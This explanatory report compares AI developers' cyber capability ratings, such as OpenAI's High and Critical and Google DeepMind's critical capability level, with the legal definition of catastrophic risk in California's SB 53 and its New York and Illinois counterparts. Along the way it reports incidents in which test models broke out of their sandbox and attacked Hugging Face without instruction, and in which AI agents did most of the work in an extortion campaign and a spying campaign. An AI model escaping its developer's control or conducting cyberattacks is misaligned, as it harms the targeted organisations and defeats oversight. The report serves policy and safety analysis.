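# How AI developers' cyber capability levels bear on catastrophic risk as defined in law

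## What the law calls catastrophic cyber risk, and what a capability level is

A capability level is a published rating of what an AI model can do in one area of risk, such as hacking into computer systems. The companies that build the most advanced models each set these ratings by their own definitions and tests. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has two levels that trigger extra safeguards, High and the more serious Critical. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its version a critical capability level, or CCL.

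California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Its central term is "catastrophic risk", roughly the danger that a model will contribute to a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. New York and Illinois have passed laws with nearly the same definition. A capability level is evidence about catastrophic risk, but none of these laws equates the two, so someone has to work out what a given level implies about the risk.

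A developer might announce its new model as High in cyber. By release day, it must also publish a summary of how it assessed catastrophic risk. The legal or safety staff who write the summary, and a state official who reads it, have to judge whether High means that the model could help cause a disaster of the size the legislature had in mind. A model rated High might be able to, but the rating could also be accurate for a model that could not.

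The question also arises at the higher level, Critical. OpenAI first placed a model there in *Path to Astra*, its September 1, 2026 announcement about a model named Astra. According to OpenAI, Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That description does not mention deaths or financial losses.

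### The California definition

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted text, defines catastrophic risk in section 22757.11(c) of the state's Business and Professions Code. In outline, it must be a "foreseeable and material risk" that what a developer does with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above a stated size, in a single incident, through one of three kinds of conduct by the model.

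The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun training such a model. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, whose gross revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The legislature defined neither "foreseeable" nor "material", but it did specify that the risk can come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. Deployment means giving outsiders the model to use, change, copy or build into other software, unless this is mainly for testing. Because development, storage and use also count, a model that has never had a customer can still pose a catastrophic risk, for example if thieves could copy it from the company's servers or if the company's own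 staff run it as an autonomous agent.

The developer's activity need not be the only cause of the harm, or even the main one. In most conceivable cyber disasters, a neglected software update and a badly designed network would also be causes. But the activity's contribution must be material, and this requirement is separate from the materiality of the risk. An attack that is almost certain to happen does not meet the contribution requirement if the model would add almost nothing to it. If the model would carry out the whole attack but the chance of that happening is very remote, the contribution is material but the risk may not be.

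Two thresholds define the size of the harm, and meeting either is enough. The casualty threshold is the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people. On a natural reading, deaths and serious injuries are counted together, so ten deaths and 41 serious injuries would meet the threshold. People often shorten this and leave out the injuries. The summary in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis for legislators, mentions only "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", although the full definition, which includes serious injuries, appears a page later.

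The money threshold is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. Property may be tangible or intangible, which presumably covers stolen funds and trade secrets as well as wrecked machines. A separate provision (section 22757.16) excludes losses in the value of equity. This matters in cyber cases because the fall in the victim's share price can be the largest figure in the news reports. If an attack forces a manufacturer to spend $400 million replacing equipment, drains $250 million from its accounts and cuts its market value by $3 billion, only $650 million clearly counts, and the attack falls short of the threshold. SB 53 has no rule on whether revenue lost while the factories stood idle counts, and a finding near the threshold could depend on the answer.

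All of the harm must arise from "a single incident". Ten unrelated attacks that cost $150 million each would not meet the threshold, even though they total $1.5 billion. The legislature left "incident" undefined as well, but if a model inserts malicious code into one widely used program and that code harms ten companies, it seems fair to call that one incident.

Finally, the incident has to involve the model itself doing one of three things:

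- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The cyber part of the definition covers a cyberattack that the model conducts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". It does not cover advice to a human hacker who stays in charge, although comparable help is enough under the weapons part.

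The definition excludes certain risks whatever their size. The exclusion most likely to come up in cyber cases covers information that a model outputs if the same information is publicly accessible, in "substantially similar form", from a source other than a foundation model (the statute's term for a general-purpose model). A hacking tutorial that the model repeats from a public website is excluded, but one otherwise available only from a rival company's chatbot is not, because that chatbot is also a foundation model. Since the exclusion is for information, it seems to offer a developer little protection when the model itself breaks into a network. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. The Assembly committee lists several of these exemptions among the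 changes that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' objections.

An attack in the summer of 2026 shows how much the harm thresholds limit what the law covers. Models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that the models were running with reduced safeguards, to allow full testing, and that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. This looks like an unsupervised cyberattack and an evasion of the developer's control. Yet none of it triggered the California law, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, and OpenAI disclosed the event voluntarily. The duty to report a "critical safety incident" under SB 53 mostly depends on death, bodily injury or a catastrophic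 harm that has already happened, though one further category covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that demonstrates increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

### Where a developer has to make the finding

Under SB 53, the question of whether a model is a catastrophic risk comes up within rules about what developers must write or must not say. The law has no procedure for formally declaring that a model is one. Four provisions matter most.

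| Provision | Who | What calls for the finding | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22757.12(a)(2) | Large frontier developers | Thresholds, in the published frontier AI framework, for judging whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk | Standing duty, with a review at least once a year |
| 22757.12(c)(2) | Large frontier developers | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results, in a public transparency report | On or before deployment of a new or substantially modified model |
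| 22757.12(d) | Large frontier developers | Summary of any assessment of risk from the company's internal use of its models, for the state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| 22757.12(e)(1) | All frontier developers | Ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management | At any time |

A frontier AI framework is the public document in which a large developer describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. Capability levels enter the law through the thresholds in this framework. The developer chooses them, and they "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", which suits a scheme like High and Critical. The thresholds screen for models with capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk. The framework must then cover what mitigations the developer applies based on the results, and how it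 reviews the assessments and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house. A model can therefore cross a threshold, and the developer can still conclude, after accounting for its safeguards, that the risk does not meet the legal definition.

The public sees that conclusion, or at least a summary of it, in the transparency report. Developers may include the report in a system card, the technical document many already publish with a model. They send their summaries of internal-use risk to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence, and those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

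The reasoning matters legally because of the ban on false statements. An exception protects a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A company that writes "no catastrophic risk" solely because its model is below Critical should have some reason to think that only Critical models can pose one. Overstating the risk could also be a problem in principle, since the ban has no exemption for misleading statements that exaggerate the danger.

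SB 53 requires a developer that finds a catastrophic risk to describe it and say how it manages it, but does not forbid deployment. The law also sets no method for the assessment, and the Assembly committee noted that the bill would not prescribe particular standards for the disclosures. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies get some power to check. This arrangement may change, though so far there are only proposals. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), a November announcement, sets out recommendations under which the state would set the baseline standards instead of the companies.

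### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's counterpart is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on March 27, 2026, so a source may describe either version. According to the law firm Cooley's comparison of the texts, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original used the term "critical harm". This meant at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages, and a large developer could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of it. The amendments removed both the term and the prohibition.

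New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the final text, and its definition of catastrophic risk matches California's almost word for word. It has the same thresholds of more than fifty people or more than one billion dollars, the same single-incident requirement, the same three kinds of conduct, the same exclusions and the same rule on equity. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The four provisions in the table all have New York equivalents. One small difference is that New York requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle their thresholds, while the California provision omits "in detail". A finding that is sound under SB 53 should carry over to New York with little change.

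Illinois enacted the third such state law on July 6, 2026, adding a yearly independent audit of large developers' compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The law takes effect on the same day as New York's.

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" to cover significant effects on the EU market that result from a powerful general-purpose model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to things like public health, safety and fundamental rights. The definition sets no threshold for casualties or monetary damage, so an assessor has to argue whether an effect is significant.

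### What a capability level is

Definitions of cyber capability levels use a few terms from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended, and an exploit is the code or sequence of steps that takes advantage of it. Finding a vulnerability and building a reliable exploit for it are different skills, and a model can be much better at the first than the second. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so even a diligent organisation has no patch to install. A hardened target is a system that follows current good security practice, with up-to-date software, tight control over who can log in, and staff or tools that watch for intruders.

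An end-to-end attack involves choosing a way in, taking over accounts, moving from machine to machine, and finally stealing or destroying something. This is a far more demanding test than any single stage, because one failure partway can end the attempt. Several steps require no clever code, only patience and the ability to recover from mistakes.

Uplift is the extra ability that a model gives an attacker compared with a stated baseline. If a moderately skilled hacker breaks into a test network in 20% of attempts with ordinary tools and in 50% with the model's help, the uplift is 30 percentage points. If the baseline is instead a hacker who already has last year's model and succeeds in 45% of attempts, the same new model adds only five points. An uplift figure therefore means very little without its baseline. The statute's exclusion for public information is a partial guide to choosing one,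 because it separates what people can find in ordinary public sources from what they can get only from AI models.

A developer can use these terms to define a capability level. It describes an ability, such as finding and exploiting zero-days in hardened targets without human help, and chooses tests that should reveal it, such as hacking puzzles, simulated company networks or trials with human experts. Its staff judge from the results whether the model has reached the level. If it has, the developer applies the safeguards it promised beforehand, for example closer monitoring of users or stronger protection against theft of the model.

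Anthropic published the first policy of this type in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Capability levels were attractive partly because anyone with access to a model can test what it does, while nobody can observe a catastrophe rate for a model that does not yet exist. Setting a level in advance also makes it harder for a company to justify skipping precautions just before a launch. Governments were asking for such policies too, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for severe risk and to publish how they would respond. When the California legislature passed SB 53, it found that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily as an industry best practice. It also found that not all of them were reporting consistently or sufficiently, and concluded that reporting should become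 mandatory.

A capability level describes a model, while catastrophic risk also depends on who can get the model, which systems are exposed, and what stands in the way of an attack. A few other terms help keep these distinct. Inherent risk is the risk before accounting for safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after them. Severe harm is the developers' own measure of what their levels guard against, and it is usually larger than the legal measure or has no figure. Statutory-scale harm is harm that reaches a threshold set in law, such as SB 53's 50 people or $1 billion. A risk model sets out the steps from a capability to a harm, with a probability or rate for each step.

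The last term, precautionary classification, means that a developer treats a model as having reached a level because it cannot rule this out, even though it has no proof. The strength of the evidence behind a label can change within weeks, as it did for Astra. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported only preliminary evidence that the model "may meet" the Critical threshold. Two weeks later, after further evaluations, OpenAI said it believed Astra did meet it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also revising the framework that contains the threshold at the time. A developer is free to redraw its levels, but SB 53 requires it to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification.

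## Comparing the developers' levels with the legal definition

The first step from a capability level to a legal finding is to read the level's definition. Each label stands for a sentence or two in a company document. That wording varies between companies, and it differs from the statute's in ways that can change the finding. A model below Critical is therefore not necessarily safe, even though Critical sounds like a synonym for "catastrophic."

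### OpenAI's High and Critical

The published definitions come from version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model reaches High in cyber if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this by automating whole attacks, from start to finish, on "reasonably hardened targets". It can also qualify by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that are "operationally relevant", which presumably means useful in a real attack.

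Critical requires much more, and a model can again qualify in two ways. With suitable tools, it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention. Alternatively, it can devise new attack strategies and carry them out against hardened targets, given only "a high level desired goal".

At the High level, OpenAI worries that more attacks of the kinds that already happen could tip the balance between attackers and defenders. It adds that a High model that could also work alone for long periods might get around OpenAI's monitoring and isolation, which would make every other risk harder to track. At the Critical level, it worries that one actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

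These levels are meant to trigger action inside the company. A High model needs strong safeguards before release and tight security during development. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The levels should trigger action early, so a model may reach one well before anyone could show that a disaster is likely.

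The High and Critical levels are meant to help prevent "severe harm", which a footnote defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The definitions of the two levels do not repeat those figures, so a reader who looks up only the level will miss them.

OpenAI has been revising the framework, so anyone who relies on a High or Critical rating should quote the version OpenAI applied when it gave the rating.

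### Google DeepMind's single cyber level

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 17, 2026) defines Google DeepMind's one critical capability level for cyber, called Cyber uplift level 1. A model reaches it if it gives attackers enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale".

Expected harm is the average of the possible amounts of damage, weighted by their probabilities. According to a footnote, "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. Google gives no number for "severe", so nobody outside the company can tell whether an attack that cost $1 billion, or killed 60 people, would qualify.

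*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's levels as capability-oriented, because they depend on what the model can do, and Google's level as outcome-oriented, because it depends on the extra harm that results. The same model could therefore be High under OpenAI's rules without reaching Google's level. Anterola and colleagues still think the two describe roughly the same harm, large-scale attacks on defended targets. That seems right about the type of attack, but the amount of damage is harder to compare because only OpenAI has published a figure.

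Google also has "tracked" capability levels, which cover models that could cause significant harm short of severe. It introduced them in version 3.1 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for models that might evade human control. There is no tracked level for cyber, although Google says it may add more. Google deems the risk acceptable if a model reaches no level, reasoning that the model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. But the only cyber level is set at severe harm, so a model could fall below it and still be able to contribute substantially to significant harm.

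### Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, collected its members' definitions in a technical report, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The report identifies two recurring ideas: that a model could let people with little expertise conduct sophisticated attacks, and that a model could carry out an entire attack on its own.

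Amazon's level mostly concerns help to human attackers. A model reaches it if it gives a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, "material uplift" in finding valuable new vulnerabilities and automating attacks on them. Microsoft has four levels, from Low to Critical. Its High level covers meaningful help to a low- or medium-skilled attacker with highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. Its Critical level also covers help to well-resourced experts.

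Meta starts from three outcomes. The first is the automated takeover of a company-sized network that follows best security practice. The second is the automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can fix them. The third is widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud.

Smaller developers have written more exact definitions. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the start-up Magic's criteria was a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. Elon Musk's company xAI defined catastrophic misuse as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, which is far closer to the legal figures than OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But when the paper was written, xAI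 had not set a capability level for cyber and relied on training its models to refuse harmful requests.

The Forum's table, accurate as of January 2026, lists a cyber threshold for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The threshold concerns enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks. Its wording came from version 2.2 of Anthropic's scaling policy, where the company said it had not yet worked out the exact threshold or the safeguards. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on February 24, eleven days after the Forum published its report, and has no cyber threshold.

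This left two similar models in different positions that April. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High. Mythos Preview did better on the same simulated network attack, as Anterola and colleagues point out, but Anthropic's scaling policy had no cyber level. A missing rating can mean that the company has no scale, so it does not imply a low score.

### Five differences from the statute

The table compares OpenAI's and Google's levels with the definition in SB 53. The New York and Illinois definitions are nearly identical to it, so the comparison should hold for them too.

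| Point of comparison | SB 53 | OpenAI High | OpenAI Critical | Google Cyber uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Same as High | "Severe", with no figure |
| One incident or many | One | Mainly many, through a larger volume of attacks | Either | Either, since expected harm adds all attacks together |
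| Who acts | The model, without meaningful human supervision | The model, though a person may direct it | The model, with at most a high-level goal from a person | A person with the model's help |
| Baseline | Excludes information available from sources other than foundation models | "Existing bottlenecks", with no date | None | A world without generative AI |
| Before or after safeguards | Not stated | Before | Before | Before |

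OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is 40 times the statute's casualty threshold and 200 times its financial threshold, if "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion. An attack that destroyed $20 billion worth of equipment would be 20 times the legal threshold but only a tenth of OpenAI's. So OpenAI could be right that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and the risk of a $20 billion attack could still be material.

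The units also differ. "Economic damage" would normally include lost business, and perhaps falling share prices, while SB 53 counts damage to or loss of property and excludes lost equity value. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safety work also addresses many smaller harms. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but a statement about catastrophic risk in the legal sense still has to use the legal definition.

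The single-incident rule makes High harder to match to the legal definition than Critical. Suppose a model lets criminals carry out 10,000 more successful attacks a year, each costing its victim $200,000. The losses would total $2 billion, which could well justify a High rating, since OpenAI's stated worry is the volume of attacks. But no single incident would come near $1 billion. Meta's fraud outcome raises the same difficulty, because it would usually consist of many frauds against separate victims.

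The expected harm in Google's level could come from many small attacks or from a small chance of a very large one. For example, an extra $1 billion a year in expected harm could mean 5,000 attacks that cost $200,000 each, or a 1% yearly chance of one attack that costs $100 billion. Only the $100 billion attack could meet the legal definition. Google's phrase "at severe scale" might refer to each attack or to the total, and an assessor would need to know which.

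Anterola and colleagues tried to convert capability levels into money. They estimated that public access to a model about as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in cyber harm worldwide, about 73% of it from low-skilled attackers using phishing, fraudulent business emails and common malware. The figures rest on the researchers' own illustrative assumptions. They compared the total with SB 53's $1 billion threshold as a rough reference point only, and warned that exceeding it does not mean that any single incident would. The Frontier Model Forum's report lists as an open question among developers how to define uplift that is spread over many novices, as opposed to uplift that helps one actor carry out a large attack.

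Critical most closely matches the statute on who carries out the attack. SB 53's cyber provision covers only attacks that a model conducts with no meaningful human oversight, and both versions of Critical describe a model that works almost entirely by itself. High is a less clear match, because a model can automate an attack from start to finish while a person picks the target, watches the progress and decides when to stop. Levels based on uplift to novices, such as Amazon's, match even less closely, since a novice who gets expert help may remain in charge throughout.

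Jackson and colleagues describe two attacks that show how hard it is to judge whether people meaningfully supervised an AI. In early 2025, a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. The agent scanned for weak points, broke in, stole data and wrote the ransom notes while its operator mostly watched. Later that year, Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. People did the rest, and a legal finding could depend on whether their part amounted to meaningful supervision. The extortion case would be too small to meet the definition even without such supervision. If all 17 victims had paid the highest ransom demanded, $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million.

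The baseline determines how much of the danger an assessor attributes to the model. For OpenAI's High level in biology, the baseline is explicitly unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The High level in cyber refers only to "existing bottlenecks", so if a rival's public model has already removed a bottleneck, it is unclear whether the next model to do so reaches High. OpenAI does give 2021 tools as an example baseline when deciding which areas of risk to track, but that test applies to a whole area, not to an individual model.

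Google's baseline is much closer to the statute's. SB 53 excludes information that people can already get from sources other than foundation models, which is roughly what a world without generative AI would contain. But when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can also consider that similarly capable models with weaker safeguards are already public, so its own release would add little risk. Amazon builds a similar comparison into the level itself by counting only uplift beyond "other publicly available research or tools".

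Jackson and colleagues object to comparisons with earlier AI models. If each model is allowed to be a little more dangerous than the last, developers can gradually come to accept a risk that they would have rejected at first. The counterargument is that a release cannot contribute much to an attack that criminals could have carried out just as easily with a rival's model. Both points have some force in law, because the statute covers the contribution of the developer's own activity but does not count another chatbot's output as public information. An assessor who adopts a developer's conclusion therefore needs to know which baseline the developer used.

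Finally, developers rate their models before counting safeguards. Google's levels apply "absent mitigation measures". A model that OpenAI rates High stays High even if monitoring and access controls mean that few attackers could get the dangerous capability out of it. The rating therefore describes inherent risk, while the decision to release the model depends on residual risk. The two can differ greatly. In Anterola and colleagues' illustrative figures, attackers' effective access would have to fall to about 1.5% of what a public release allows before the extra yearly harm dropped below $1 billion, and the model's level would stay the same throughout. The statutory definition does not mention safeguards, which leaves room to argue about whether a finding should count them.

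Both the developers' levels and the law use vague words, which makes them harder to compare. Jackson and colleagues criticise the industry's use of "meaningful", "material", "significant" and "reasonably" without definitions. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers have to use judgment about what counts as significant uplift, and that there is limited agreement on best practice in security, on which the idea of a hardened target depends. SB 53 itself uses "material" without defining it, and a reader may take a developer's "material uplift" to mean a material contribution under the statute, though the developer chose the phrase for another purpose.

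### Levels without legal risk, and legal risk without levels

Because of these differences, a model can reach a level without posing a catastrophic risk. For example, a model might be able to break into the networks of medium-sized companies from start to finish, where a typical victim loses a few hundred thousand dollars and recovers within weeks. High is an accurate rating for this model. But if the developer's assessors have also looked for ways in which one such attack could spread to thousands of victims or shut down something vital, and found no more than a remote chance of either, the model does not meet the legal definition. The assessors can use the rating to decide what to investigate, but they cannot infer the result from it.

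A model rated below High could also cause harm that exceeds the legal threshold. For example, a model might never find a new vulnerability and fail against any well-defended network, but still be able to work unsupervised through a list of published flaws and break into poorly maintained industrial equipment. Its developer might reasonably rate it below High, because it discovers nothing and the equipment is not reasonably hardened. If it disabled the controls at a badly protected chemical plant and 60 people were seriously injured, the harm would exceed the legal threshold.

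Jackson and colleagues make a more general version of this criticism. They think industry thresholds focus too much on novel and extreme capabilities and can miss how AI changes the ordinary techniques that most attackers use. The Frontier Model Forum notes that most frameworks also contain little about highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, although these may be able to do the most harm. A model could help novices too little to reach Amazon's level and still help a government hacking team attack a power grid. Whether this would meet SB 53's definition again depends on how much of the attack the team left to the model.

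A gap in the developers' levels may not matter in law. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the High level requires automation, while AI might give human hackers a massive boost before it automates anything. This seems a fair criticism of OpenAI's safety policy. It has less force in a finding under SB 53, because the law's cyber provision also does not cover human hackers who get a boost from a model but stay in charge.

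Google's framework is most likely to lead to a wrong inference about models just below its one cyber level. For biological and other weapons, Google gives harm that is significant but not severe its own level. For cyber, a model in that band reaches no level, and the framework deems its risk acceptable. Such a model could still pose a material risk of a $2 billion attack if "severe" harm starts at a few billion dollars or more, but there is no such gap if it starts at or below the legal threshold. Google gives no figure, so a statement that a model has not reached Cyber uplift level 1 cannot by itself support a finding of no catastrophic risk.

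### The frameworks written for the statute

Two developers have tried to address the mismatch with a separate document for regulators. Anthropic was the first major company to do so. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic says the document covers SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, and includes a tiered system for rating models on cyber offence, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. Its voluntary scaling policy remains in place.

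Anthropic's scaling policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A footnote says that Anthropic addresses specific legal thresholds, such as those in SB 53, in separate compliance documents. So if Anthropic writes in a report under the scaling policy that catastrophic risk is low, it is referring to harms far larger than a $1 billion attack, and the compliance framework covers the legal question. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the scaling policy's thresholds cover weapons, misaligned systems and automated research, while the compliance framework assesses cyber offence.

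According to Jackson and colleagues, the compliance framework does identify risk tiers for AI-enabled cyber offence, based on factors including how novel the model's attacks are, how persistent it is and how far it automates the work. Automation bears directly on the statute's requirement that the model act without meaningful supervision. Novelty and persistence are signs of a capable attacker but don't measure harm. An assessor would still have to explain how an attack by a model in the highest tier could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion.

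OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* goes further towards connecting the capability levels with the legal definition, since it includes both the levels and the legal figures. It serves as OpenAI's frontier AI framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of its safety framework for the European Union's code of practice. In it, OpenAI warns that the older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

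The document has three tiers for cyber. Tier 1 covers both models that offer no more than public resources do and models that give material technical help to active operations with known methods. Tier 2 restates High and adds that the model provides "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". Tier 3 repeats Critical almost word for word. A reader who sees High in an OpenAI system card can therefore at least look for the corresponding discussion under Tier 2.

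The statutory figures appear a few pages earlier, in a definition of systemic risk that covers both the Californian and the European terms. It refers to foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, "including" the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. Like many summaries of the law, this definition omits serious injuries, but the word "including" means that it does not rule them out. OpenAI also says elsewhere in the document that it means catastrophic risk as California defines it. It is safest to apply the statute rather than this paraphrase.

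A more serious problem is that OpenAI now has two different thresholds for severe harm. The Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the governance framework includes an incident with 51 deaths. Yet Tiers 2 and 3 use the descriptions of High and Critical, which OpenAI had set with the much larger harm in mind. Models would presumably become capable of causing a $1 billion disaster before a $200 billion one, so one would expect a lower capability threshold for the legal purpose. Tier 1 is the closest to this, but it also includes models no more useful than a search engine.

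One set of levels could serve for both scales, because the damage from a cyberattack depends heavily on how far it spreads and whom it hits, so the same capability might produce a $1 billion incident on one occasion and a $100 billion incident on another. But in the framework, OpenAI gives neither this argument nor any other for reusing the levels. It says that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyber offence and that its tiers incorporate risk estimates, but the published tiers include no probabilities or amounts of damage, so readers have to work out how Tier 2 or Tier 3 relates to "more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion".

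The governance framework also splits the statute's cyber provision between two risk categories. OpenAI defines cyber offence as the risk of "enabling" large-scale attacks, for example by lowering barriers for malicious actors, so that category mainly covers people who misuse a model. Crimes that a model commits on its own, such as extortion and theft, fall under loss of control. The three tiers in that category measure how well a model works alone, deceives people and avoids monitoring, but not its hacking skill, apart from a reference to inserting hidden vulnerabilities into software.

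SB 53, by contrast, covers unsupervised cyberattacks and unsupervised extortion in the same provision. A model that broke into a bank by itself and demanded a ransom would involve both of OpenAI's categories, and its rating in each could look moderate even if the combination was dangerous. An assessor who read only the cyber tier would miss the evidence from the other category. OpenAI applies these risk processes to models it has released, and to internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. SB 53's definition is broader and covers risk from the development, storage and use of any frontier model.

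OpenAI says in its governance framework that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It did the same with Astra. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on recent internal evaluations and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" Critical capability. OpenAI did not say it believed the model had reached that level until more than three weeks later. During those weeks, a precautionary rating of Critical was good evidence that OpenAI was worried and a good reason to restrict the model, but much weaker evidence that Astra could do what the definition of Critical describes.

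## Checking the tests behind a reported level

After establishing what a level means, an assessor checks how strong the evidence is that the model has reached it. A developer can give the same rating to a model that has broken into a current web browser and to one that has done so well on practice puzzles that nobody can be sure it falls below that level. The system card usually shows which kind of evidence supports the rating, though often many pages after the summary.

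### Four claims that look alike

Developers describe where a model stands in four ways, and a headline can easily turn any of them into "rated High" or "rated Critical".

| Wording | What the developer is claiming | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold crossed | A test score has passed a mark that calls for a closer look | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
| "Cannot rule out" | The evidence does not exclude that the model has reached the level | Astra and Critical, August 7, 2026 |
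| "Treated as High" | The company is applying the safeguards for that level, for whatever reason | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 |
| "Meets the threshold" | The company believes that the model has the capability in the definition | Astra and Critical, September 1, 2026 |

Google sets its alert thresholds low enough that a model should cross one before it reaches the critical capability level. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that the model had crossed the alert threshold for cyber without reaching that level, and that the company would keep its mitigations in place anyway.

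"Cannot rule out" means that the evidence is inconclusive, and more evidence can settle the question either way. Google at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its level for biological and other weapons, but later analysis convinced it that the model had not. In Astra's case, further tests convinced OpenAI that the model did meet Critical. Google also adds a safety margin for the limits of its tests and threat models before it uses the phrase, so some of the models it describes this way are probably below the level.

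"Treated as High" describes a company's decision, which can rest on anything from strong proof to mere doubt. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High because of doubt, writing in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High in cyber. It later used the same verb for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper relatives of Astra, in an appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

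An overview can also present a level more firmly than the detailed pages of the same document. In the overview of its assessment of Astra, OpenAI states with equal firmness that the model reaches Critical in cyber and High in biology and chemistry. The detailed pages on cyber match this, since OpenAI says there that it believes Astra meets the threshold, but the pages on biology are weaker. Astra scored above OpenAI's marks on three of the four biology tests, but two of those three may have become too easy to be useful. OpenAI concludes that, as a precaution, it should treat Astra as High, and adds that laboratory studies might change this.

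### Tests that can rule a level out but not in

In the simplest cyber tests, known as capture-the-flag challenges, the solver has to break into a small prepared system and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, which makes scoring easy. OpenAI found that GPT-5 solved 27% of a set of these challenges in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% three months later, but neither model reached the company's High level for cyber capability.

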